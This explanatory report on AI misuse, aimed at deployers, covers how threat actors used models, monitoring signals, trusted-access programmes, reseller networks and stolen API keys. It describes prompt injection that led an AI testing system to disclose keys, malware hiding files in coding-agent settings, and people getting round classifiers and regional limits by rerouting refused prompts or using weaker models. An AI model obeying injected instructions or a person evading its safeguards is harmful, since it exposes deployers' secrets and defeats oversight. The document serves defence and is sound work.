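An October case reached more people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian group that targeted Latin America through a supposed research centre, and an Iranian group that used false journalists' names. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five on a six-category scale of reach, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted. But little of that reach was due to AI. The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and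 Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, produced much of the centre's published research.

Google's evidence comes from a wider range of places. Its analysts monitor abuse of Gemini and also learn from Mandiant, its unit that helps organisations after a break-in. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers most often use AI as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting. But it also reported several kinds of activity that a monitor could pick out:

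- A North Korean group called APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check code that exploits them.
- Some users claimed to be security experts in order to get help with finding flaws.
- Malware on Android phones sent descriptions of the screen to Gemini with the same built-in instructions each time, and Gemini's answers told it where to tap.
- Some attackers created accounts automatically and switched between them to exploit free trials and avoid usage limits.

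The May edition also described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed a criminal group had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker doesn't yet know about. Google had not seen the prompts but inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not think the group had used Gemini.

### How much AI adds to an attacker's abilities

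Anthropic makes the strongest claim of the three companies, which is that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and lone operators. One of its examples is a French-speaking activist who targeted political parties, media and related organisations in Europe. Working alone, the activist gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google gave a similar warning in September.

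OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described the cyber activity the company had stopped as following well-known patterns. Part of the difference is timing, because models have improved greatly since then. Subject matter also explains some of it, since using a model to write thousands of comments for an influence operation doesn't make people read them. Anthropic agrees that influence operations often fail to find a real audience, and Google reported in May that AI had not given these operations any breakthrough capabilities.

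There is strong evidence that AI saves attackers time in intrusions. Anthropic's cases give less support to the idea that it turns novices into experts. One of the GTG-10007 students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new kind of technique. Nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI. The activist's case supports the idea better, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

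The companies also seemed to disagree about autonomy. In September, Anthropic described operations in which agents broke into systems and stole data for hours or days with little human input. That month, Google said it had not seen any fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). But Google also described an attacker whose agents stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, solving technical problems without an operator. The disagreement may be mostly about definitions. In Anthropic's cases, people generally still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and Google may not count such operations as fully autonomous.

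By November, Google had found an attack that met its standard for full automation. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system compared widely used software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked organisations that had not yet installed it. No person was involved at any stage of the intrusion. The system worked quickly but left many traces.

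Otto also reports that Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count alone doesn't show how much. In October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of a security update for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Attackers can evidently produce far more code than before, though much of it is useless.

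### Abuse that the reports miss

All of these reports cover only detected abuse, and some kinds are much easier to detect than others. OpenAI learned a great deal about the Chinese campaigns because the operators uploaded their own work reports, which more careful operators would not have done. Google recognised AI's part in the zero-day exploit from explanatory comments that the criminals could have deleted.

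Providers cannot see some abuse at all. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected case in which a China-linked group ran models with downloadable weights inside cloud systems it had broken into, so no commercial provider could monitor its prompts. A provider that does find an operation may still not learn the outcome. Anthropic often sees influence campaigns while people are preparing them, but has to rely on outside research to learn what happened after publication.

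The reports are also a poor guide to everyday abuse of a deployer's product, because providers look for spies, organised criminals and propaganda networks. A customer who talks a shop's AI assistant into an undeserved refund is unlikely to appear in them, but such fraud may be common. A deployer needs to consider what its own product can do and who would profit from manipulating it.

### Choosing signals

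Actions are usually better evidence of abuse than topics. Many people ask about malware for honest reasons, but there are far fewer innocent explanations for an agent collecting passwords from one machine and using them to log in to several others. One is an approved security test, which a deployer can rule out by checking a list of such tests.

Repetition can also be a sign of abuse. APT45's thousands of prompts and the fake news sites' fixed format would have stood out in a chat product, but a company that translates product descriptions also sends thousands of requests in one format, perhaps all night. The deployer needs to know what each customer or internal project normally does before it can decide that a pattern is suspicious.

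Location and language are weaker signals. OpenAI could treat a hidden connection from China as a breach of its rules, but most deployers have honest customers who use VPNs or write in one language and ask for answers in another. These signals can support a case that already has other evidence, but they shouldn't start one by themselves.

Coding agents need extra attention because attackers now target them. SiliconANGLE reports that a criminal group planted malicious code in software projects that AI coding assistants copy. The group's password-stealing program also hid files in the settings folders of Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool, where they looked like normal clutter. In an Anthropic case, attackers placed instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then disclosed the company's keys. A deployer should watch for changes to an agent's settings and for any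 attempt by the agent to read passwords or keys that its task doesn't require.

How quickly an organisation must respond depends on what the attacker can do next. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A daily review of the logs would have found this too late. Software should pause such activity automatically and alert a person. Misuse that causes harm more slowly, such as writing propaganda, can usually wait for a person to review it.

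The table applies this to a customer-facing assistant, an internal coding agent, and a service that resells model access to other businesses with the provider's permission. "At once" means an automatic pause and an alert, and "same day" means a person reviews the case before the day ends. "Cloud" means the company that runs the deployer's rented machines. If that company also serves the model, it can also see the provider's signals.

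| Product | Kind of abuse | Signal | Data needed | Who can see it | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing assistant | Tricking it into a refund or discount | A proposed action outside the shop's rules, or several rejected actions in one conversation | Tool calls, order history and refund rules | Deployer | At once |
| Customer-facing assistant | Obtaining other people's data | A request for a record that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer | Customer's identity and tool calls | Deployer | At once |
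| Customer-facing assistant | Using it as a free general-purpose model | Long runs of unrelated requests in a fixed format | Topics, timing and volume for each user | Deployer; provider may see a rise in total use | Same day |
| Customer-facing assistant | Writing scams or propaganda | Batches of short messages in different invented voices | Text from several conversations and account details | Deployer in its own product; provider across products | Same day |
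| Internal coding agent | Prompt injection | The agent reads outside text, then opens a file of keys or contacts an unfamiliar address | Text the agent read, tool calls and network records | Deployer; cloud may see the connection | At once |
| Internal coding agent | Tampering with its tools | An unexplained change to the agent's settings, or a new tool that nobody approved | File changes and a list of approved tools | Deployer | At once |
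| Internal coding agent | Breaking into other systems | Commands that list accounts, collect passwords or log in to other machines | Tool calls, login records and approved security tests | Deployer; provider sees the commands; cloud may see the connections | At once |
| Internal coding agent | Unapproved search for software flaws | Long runs of decompiling with no matching project | Tool calls, timing and project records | Deployer and provider | Same day |
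| Resold service | Use of a stolen key | A sudden rise in use, or use from an unfamiliar network | Key, network address and volume | Deployer and provider; cloud if the key was on its machines | At once |
| Resold service | Running a hacking operation | Repeated rebuilding of malware to avoid detection, or saved lists of targets and stolen passwords | Prompts, tool calls and links between sessions | Provider; deployer if it keeps the content | At once |
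| Resold service | Fake accounts or unauthorised reselling | Many new accounts with the same payment details or near-identical prompts | Sign-up, payment and usage records | Deployer; provider if it can tell the end users apart | Same day |
| Resold service | Unauthorised distillation | Large-scale collection of answers across linked accounts | Volume, range of topics and links between accounts | Provider; deployer for its own customers | Same day |

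## Deciding who may use the model and for what

Monitoring catches abuse only after somebody has access to the model. Providers and deployers can act earlier by deciding who gets an account, how much a new account can do and which capabilities need separate approval. Each check makes abuse harder but also turns away some honest users, so checks should be stricter for models that could do more harm.

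### Accounts, identity, region and volume

The least restrictive option is to require no account. A shop can reasonably let anyone ask its assistant about delivery times, because a stranger can do little harm with the answer. But the shop can't link an anonymous visitor's requests from one day to the next, and a visitor it blocks can come back from another network address. Registration gives the shop a history to examine and an account to suspend. Registering takes honest users some time and reduces their privacy, but adversaries can do it with little effort because they can create email addresses automatically. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes a bird-flu researcher who used a privacy-focused email service and an automatically generated user name.

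Asking for payment makes each extra account more expensive and gives the provider card details to compare across accounts. It also excludes people without a card the provider accepts, and criminals get round it with stolen cards.

Identity checks require applicants to provide more information. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets the terms for security professionals who want fewer restrictions, asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Some honest applicants have no suitable document or don't want to share one, and adversaries use false identities. Even a genuine check shows only who opened the account, and somebody else may use it later. OpenAI reduces this risk in its security programme by requiring individuals to have a physical security key, a small device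 used to sign in. OpenAI warns that a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never recover the account.

Regional limits exclude a country's students and hospitals along with its military laboratories. Customers elsewhere can also lose access if a government changes the rules. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 became unavailable in 2026 and that Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls. Turner, in the news site DIGIT, reported that Anthropic was also preparing to restore worldwide access to Fable 5. Adversaries in excluded countries use a VPN or rent a server in the United States to make their requests appear to come from a permitted place. A provider can make this harder by comparing the network address with the payment card and business registration.

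Rate limits apply whoever the user is. Suppose a provider limits each new account to L requests a day, and an adversary wants N requests a day. The adversary needs N/L accounts. If each account costs c to create and lasts T days before the provider bans it, replacing the banned accounts costs about

(N × c) / (L × T) per day.

A rate limit works much better alongside other controls than alone. To use invented numbers, an adversary who wanted to send 100,000 requests a day under a limit of 500 per account would need 200 accounts. If each account cost $5 and lasted ten days, the adversary would spend $100 a day on replacements. If an identity check raised the price of an account to $50 and monitoring cut its life to two days, the adversary would spend $5,000 a day.

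The limit also affects a start-up whose product becomes popular in its first week. Adversaries can avoid it by letting accounts age or stealing established ones, and it does little to stop someone who needs only a few answers. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour.

Providers can also give new accounts fewer features. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it stopped letting new API accounts edit earlier parts of a conversation and still keep the record of the model's reasoning, a technique used to copy models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that existing accounts would keep the feature until later models, to limit disruption.

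A deployer can apply the same idea to actions. The shop could let guests ask general questions, require a login for order details and allow automatic refunds only on accounts with a history of purchases. This would prevent people from opening new accounts to obtain automatic refunds, and most customers would not notice the restriction.

### Separate approval for risky capabilities

Checking everybody's identity thoroughly would be expensive and would put off many ordinary users. A provider can instead leave most of a model's capabilities open to everyone and restrict the most dangerous ones to users it has vetted, an arrangement called trusted access.

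Anthropic lets anyone use Fable but requires approval for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers detect certain risky requests, a less capable Opus model answers instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said these "fallbacks" occurred in under 5% of sessions.

Biologists were affected much more than that average suggests. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 at first passed almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, to another model. Anthropic rewrote the rules in August and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went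 to Opus 5.

Fable and Mythos share a model, so the difference between their test scores gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Anthropic reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. On a science test of the 5.2 models, the gap was less than one percentage point. The reduction would probably be far larger for a virologist, because broad tests contain few questions in any one restricted field.

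OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. The table gives the main terms of both companies' programmes as of early December 2026. A "red team" tests an organisation's defences by attacking them with permission.

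| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What approval adds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra | Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models including GPT-6.2 Astra | Stronger verification; GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval |
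| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether flaws are real | Organisations must confirm that they use multi-factor login and replace API keys at least every seven days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and development of exploits | Up to 75 users, background checks and evidence of security work |
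| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users, and a review with the US government |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers | Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research | Vetting; safeguards in other fields still apply |

All three of Anthropic's security tiers include Mythos 5.2, so an independent researcher can use it after passing the checks for Defense Access. From 15 December 2026, that tier will no longer allow long-lived API keys and will require login methods that a fake website can't capture.

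OpenAI grants approval to a particular organisation, workspace or project, and for particular models. An administrator then has to turn it on for the right people or projects, and with newer models it applies only to requests that specify it. Some refusals remain even in the Red tier. Approval doesn't include zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. It also doesn't permit anyone to test systems without their owner's permission. According to OpenAI, the programme doesn't configure the customer's tools or environment, so the customer's own software still has to keep an agent within the systems it may test.

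A deployer also can't put Daybreak inside a product for its own customers, although OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each outside service, and it doesn't yet accept products whose customers can write prompts to the model. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data, and it keeps its biology safeguards in place for users approved for security work. These limits reduce the damage if the company approves the wrong person or a criminal steals an approved account.

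### Five biology cases and the argument for verified users

Anthropic bases its argument for trusted access in biology largely on five cases in its September report. In these cases, people got round its regional restrictions and used Claude for research that could lead to medicines or to weapons. Anthropic describes them as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

In two cases, the classifiers restricted the work as intended. One began with a grant application to alter how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Claude's classifier blocked the request. Anthropic then found that it came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose developer had built a way to send prompts to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse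 them.

In the other case, the bird-flu researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher did all of it on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

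The other three cases met little or no resistance. A reseller's customer used Opus 5 to write the hour-long grant application, which concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project would make the virus less dangerous by deleting a gene that helps it disable immune defences, but the same knowledge could help somebody preserve or strengthen that ability. In the last two cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. One researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so the classifier allowed most of this work.

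Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in dual-use fields. As with malware, the same question about a venom might come from someone developing a medicine or a weapon. Openly malicious requests tend to come from less sophisticated people, because skilled adversaries describe their work as beneficial. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so they would have given honest but misleading answers if asked about their purpose.

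Anthropic says trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological help. The provider would still use classifiers for the most dangerous content, but would also check the account and the institution behind it and keep records that could reveal misuse.

The argument that classifiers can't detect intent is convincing, but identity checks can't detect it either. The scientists in these cases could probably have shown genuine qualifications, and so could a Biopreparat researcher. A provider running a trusted access programme would exclude them only if it distrusted their institution or government, which is partly a political judgement. Verification does let the provider compare a request with the applicant's stated work and question the institution they name, which would have something to lose if it lied.

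The cases are also limited evidence of danger, and Anthropic does not take them to show that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. It found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science. It banned the accounts in the toxin cases for breaking its regional rules.

Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI similarly lets vetted organisations use its general models for legitimate biology after they give details of themselves and their plans. It directs those who need its most capable biology tools to a separate programme, GPT-Rosalind.

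### Who is left out and who decides

Vetting favours large institutions because they already have the documents that providers ask for. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, and has a client reference or similar evidence from the past year. A talented tester who works alone can't apply. R&D World reported that Anthropic's biology programme began by invitation, with selected US organisations. OpenAI offers its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause difficulty for some researchers doing beneficial work.

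Honest users can also struggle to get access when it depends on two companies. In *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a developer of security software complained that Claude Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable there because it blocked most prompts. Anthropic told the developer to apply through Cursor, but Cursor was still working on an application process and planned to offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic's current terms let users of other companies' platforms apply, but the platform still has to supply an enrolment link.

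Both companies have tried to widen access. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and maintainers of open-source software to apply for subsidised use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. These subsidies make the models more affordable but don't help competent applicants who lack the right paperwork.

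Another objection is that a few companies now decide who gets the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Forrester objects that Anthropic decides what level of risk is acceptable for security teams around the world without real public governance. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Mythos to find flaws in software, so it may be judging applications from competing security companies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

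The US government helps review Specialized Access, which provides some outside scrutiny, but a power company in another country may not find that reassuring. Somebody has to decide who gets these capabilities, unless the provider releases them to everyone or to no one. Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to an independent body would make the decisions easier to trust.

Applicants can also lie, for example when Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they carry out background checks and control their staff's devices. Anthropic reduces this risk by asking for evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and says that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It also enforces some rules in software. For example, a workspace without the required key settings doesn't receive the extra capabilities. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak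 onboarding* describes a business check by an outside company, Persona, followed by OpenAI's own review.

These measures should stop many ordinary criminals, but an intelligence service has the money to set up a real company, hire certified testers and wait a year before it applies. Trusted access is therefore weakest against states, which are also the adversaries that most concern Anthropic in biology. The provider still needs to monitor the people it has approved.

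### Reseller networks

Adversaries who can't pass the checks, or don't want to, can buy access from an unauthorised reseller network. Anthropic describes networks that create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. The customer sends a request to the reseller, whose software forwards it through one of these accounts and returns the answer. If the provider bans that account, the software can switch to another.

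This arrangement defeats most access checks because they examine the reseller's accounts, not the customer. The request arrives from a server in a permitted country, the identity on the account is false or belongs to someone else, and the reseller spreads traffic across a pool of accounts so that each stays under its rate limit. An account's history can also mislead because it may mix the work of several people. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days.

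People use resellers for ordinary fraud as well as sensitive research. A China-based studio used a reseller network to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. Most of the accounts involved were linked to reseller networks.

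Authorised intermediaries can also prevent a provider from seeing how its model is used. The platform behind the chikungunya application reached Claude through a service with ZDR, which hid the content of its requests. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with ZDR. A company authorised to resell a model therefore needs to check its own customers, because the provider may be unable to.

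A deployer might use a reseller without realising that it is unauthorised, perhaps because the price is low or the provider doesn't serve its country. This carries several risks:

- The service can stop without warning when the provider bans the accounts behind it.
- The reseller may save the deployer's prompts and answers, including customers' personal data, and sell them. Anthropic found that some companies buy such records to train their own models.
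- The answers may come from a different model. The chikungunya platform sent some prompts to a competitor's model, and some AI companies sent their users' requests to Claude without telling them. A deployer's safety tests would then apply to a model that its customers aren't using.
- The deployer may be paying for access stolen from another business, and its requests may share an account with a criminal's.

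A contract with the reseller offers little protection, since a business that relies on false identities is unlikely to honour it. Before sending any data, the deployer should ask the model's provider to confirm that the reseller has permission. If the reseller charges much less than the provider, the deployer has reason to ask how the reseller gets its access.

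## Protecting keys and limiting what a manipulated model can do

A deployer that buys its access honestly can still supply a reseller network, because some of these networks run on stolen keys. Security researchers call the theft of model access "LLMjacking". Thieves take API keys and cloud credentials. The cloud credentials give access to a company's rented machines and often to models. Deployers have to protect their keys and also limit the damage if an attacker manipulates the model. These two jobs overlap, because a manipulated model can sometimes reveal the keys to its own service.

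### How keys leak

According to Paz, AWS's incident responders find that exposed long-term credentials are the most common way for attackers to get in. These credentials can work for months or years, so an attacker can use a copy long after a developer left it somewhere by mistake. Anthropic found that its customers had exposed keys in public code, mobile apps, websites, chatbots and containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). Anyone who downloads such an app or container also gets the key.

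Thieves automate the search for keys. A French-speaking criminal whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, unpack them and scan them for secrets. Software then checked which credentials worked and sent those to a Telegram group.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) measures how quickly a thief uses a stolen key. The pseudonymous researcher helps run decoy servers, which offered files containing fake AWS credentials that raise an alarm when somebody tries them. Over six days, one attacker took 53 sets of credentials and tried each within ten seconds of stealing it, using the cheapest text-generating model on Amazon's Bedrock service. The attacker also looked for the settings files of coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and disguised its requests as visits from AI companies' web crawlers.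 No security team can replace a key in ten seconds, so the main defence is to keep keys out of such files.

Attackers also target gateways, which are programs that sit between a company's applications and several model providers and usually hold a key for each provider. Anthropic saw several attackers use prompt injection to extract keys from companies that ran LiteLLM, a popular gateway. Attackers scan more broadly for exposed AI systems, too. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

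Some thieves set up websites that offer cheap access to several models and ask visitors to download a program that looks like Claude Code. The program sends every password, key and login session on the machine to the thief. It also steals any new keys, so the victim has to clean the machine before replacing the stolen ones.

A key can also leak from another company, as the ShinyHunters thefts from software vendors showed. A deployer that has to give a vendor a key should therefore create one for that vendor alone, with a low spending limit.

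### What thieves gain and what they have done

Anthropic says a thief can benefit from a stolen key by selling it, using it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and hiding behind the owner's identity. The known cases include all three.

The security company Sysdig first reported LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes how attackers broke into a server through a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and stole its cloud credentials. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services. On Bedrock, it sent a deliberately invalid request because the error message would show whether the credentials had access to a model. It also checked whether the victim was recording prompts. Sysdig found signs that the attackers planned to sell access through a proxy, the kind of forwarding software that reseller networks use.

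Brucato estimated the worst case for a victim. Bedrock then allowed up to 500,000 tokens a minute on Claude 2, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. A thief who used the full allowance in four of Amazon's regions would cost the victim

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day.

Actual bills have since exceeded that calculated figure. Google's Mandiant unit has handled cases in which charges passed $100,000 in a single day, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. In one case, the thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports from the same research that total charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

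Resale explains much of this. One reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs. The reseller would have had to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay those costs itself. Google also found that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in running the resale service.

Microsoft has gone to court to stop one such business. It noticed in late July 2024 that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, and it sued ten unidentified people that December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139. The group collected the keys from public sources. Some members built tools to get round the safeguards on AI services,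 others adapted the tools and sold access, and the buyers used them to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

A court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Members began to blame each other, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its complaint alleges that one of them also ran a proxy using what appeared to be stolen Google keys. The lawsuit disrupted this group, and Microsoft considers it a powerful deterrent, but Google's findings from late 2026 suggest that the wider trade has kept growing.

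In Anthropic's cases from 2026, the thieves mostly used the keys themselves. GTG-50029, the French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations, used only stolen keys for a month. The activist wrote a scanner that found keys in public containers and tested them. A proxy then rotated between the working keys, so the activist's requests were mixed with those of each key's owner. In one attack, the activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform.

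The ShinyHunters affiliates switched to using a victim's keys for their attacks as soon as they had them. They used one stolen key for three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and continued to attack a nonprofit. One of them also worked on a shop for stolen payment cards during those weeks.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who used to attack hotel-booking and financial companies, carried out the prompt injection against an AI company's automated testing system, which held production keys for several model providers. The criminal used these keys to continue attacking the same company and others, and tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but more than a dozen attempts to reach it failed. All the keys came from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

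### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Deployers should assume that some keys will leak, and make each one less useful to a thief. They should first use credentials that expire quickly. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*, short-term keys last at most 12 hours and work only in the region where the customer created them. A thief who finds one in an app several weeks after the app's release can't use it. AWS recommends its long-term keys only for trying out the service.

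Expiry doesn't help against a thief who uses the key immediately or still has access to the machine that issues new ones. AWS describes a September 2025 case in which an attacker used a flaw in a web application to obtain the server's temporary credentials. About an hour and a half after the first suspicious request, the attacker was querying a model. The theft would have failed if the server had been set to release credentials only to programs that first obtain a separate token.

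Some services still need long-term keys. The deployer should keep these on its own servers, in a system built for storing secrets, and have its mobile app send requests to the server instead of calling the model directly. It also needs to replace the keys regularly. AWS allows two long-term keys per user (*API keys for Amazon Bedrock*), so a team can move its software to the second before cancelling the first. The ShinyHunters affiliates used a company's stolen key for three weeks. If the company had replaced its key every seven days, they would have had to steal a new one at least twice to keep access for that long.

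Each service should have its own key. If a shop's customer assistant, coding agent and nightly translation job share one key, the team can't cancel it without stopping all three. Sharing also makes theft harder to notice. A translation job normally runs from one machine, with one program and one model, so a request from anywhere else stands out. On a shared key, the same request might come from a developer trying something new.

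The key should also allow only what the service needs. The web application in AWS's case did not need any model, but its credentials gave access to Bedrock. When the attacker tried to create a new administrator account, AWS's permission system blocked the attempt, so the attacker turned to the models. If the credentials had also lacked permission to use Bedrock, the attack could have ended there.

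Narrow permissions matter even to organisations that don't use AI. Sugue reports that in several of Mandiant's cases, the thieves turned on model services that the victim had never activated. An organisation can block models across all its cloud accounts and allow them only where a team needs them. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. It also recommends restricting keys by model and amount of use, and protecting cloud and developer accounts with login methods that a fake website can't capture.

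A spending cap stops the service when spending reaches a limit, whereas an alert only notifies someone. On AWS, a customer can set its budget tool to remove an account's permissions automatically when spending passes a threshold. This protects the shop from a huge bill, but it would also switch off the customer assistant during an unusually busy sale, and an attacker could trigger it deliberately. Strict caps therefore suit test systems and internal tools, while a customer-facing product may need an early alert and a much higher cap.

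### What spending alerts catch

Suppose a shop normally spends $300 a day on its model. It sets one alert at $450 a day and another at $13,500 a month, which is thirty times the daily threshold. A thief starts using the shop's key on the first day of the month. The figures are invented, and the last column gives the cost of the theft if nobody acts on the alerts.

| Thief's use per day | Total per day | Daily alert | Monthly alert | Cost of theft over 30 days |
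|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | $9,300 | Day 1 | Day 2 | $270,000 |
| $300 | $600 | Day 1 | Day 23 | $9,000 |
| $60 | $360 | Never | Never | $1,800 |

The monthly alert adds little here. The thief who uses $300 a day doubles the shop's spending, but if the theft starts on the 1st, the month's total doesn't pass $13,500 until day 23. If it starts on the 17th of a thirty-day month, the total ends that month at $13,200, and the alert doesn't go off until day 23 of the next. The daily alert works much better, but the thief who uses $9,000 a day spends $375 an hour, and cloud companies' billing figures can be several hours old. The shop should also set a limit on tokens per minute, which works immediately.

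Neither alert catches the $60 thief. The shop could lower its daily limit to $350, but then an ordinary busy day might trigger the alert, and staff who receive many false alarms tend to stop reading them. The evidence is more likely to be a change in how somebody uses the key, such as a new network address, an unfamiliar program or a model the service has never called before. In AWS's case from September 2025, the recorded model request used 944 input tokens and 126 output tokens. It would have cost almost nothing, but it came from a web application that should never have called a model, and it was made in a different region from the attacker's earlier activity.

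### Alerts on changed behaviour

GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, can raise three kinds of alert about AI use. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* explains what each one measures.

The "Anomalous model invocation" alert is the one most likely to catch the $60 thief. It compares a request with the past behaviour of the whole AWS account and of the identity (a user or service with its own credentials) that made the request. The comparison covers the type of request, the model, the network address and the organisation that owns it, and the program that sent the request.

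"Cost harvesting" uses a baseline of average input and output volume in tokens. AWS designed it for attackers who send very long or malformed prompts to run up the victim's bill. GuardDuty looks for other unusual signs besides high volume before raising the alert, which should reduce false alarms when a product becomes popular. A thief whose requests are about as long as the owner's may not trigger this alert.

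GuardDuty's "Direct prompt injection" alert relies on a separate Amazon filter called Guardrails rather than on a baseline. The customer has to set up the filter to look for attacks in prompts, and GuardDuty raises the alert when the filter detects one with high confidence. Customers who haven't turned on the filter won't get the alert. The filter can also be set to report an attack without blocking it, so customers need to check which option they have chosen.

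GuardDuty gives all three alerts a default severity of "low". A security team that looks only at high-severity alerts would miss them, so a deployer should change its own rules to make sure somebody sees them. The first two alerts cover only Bedrock and SageMaker, another Amazon service for running models, and the third covers only Bedrock. If the shop also holds a key from OpenAI or Anthropic, it needs to do its own comparison of that key's use with past behaviour.

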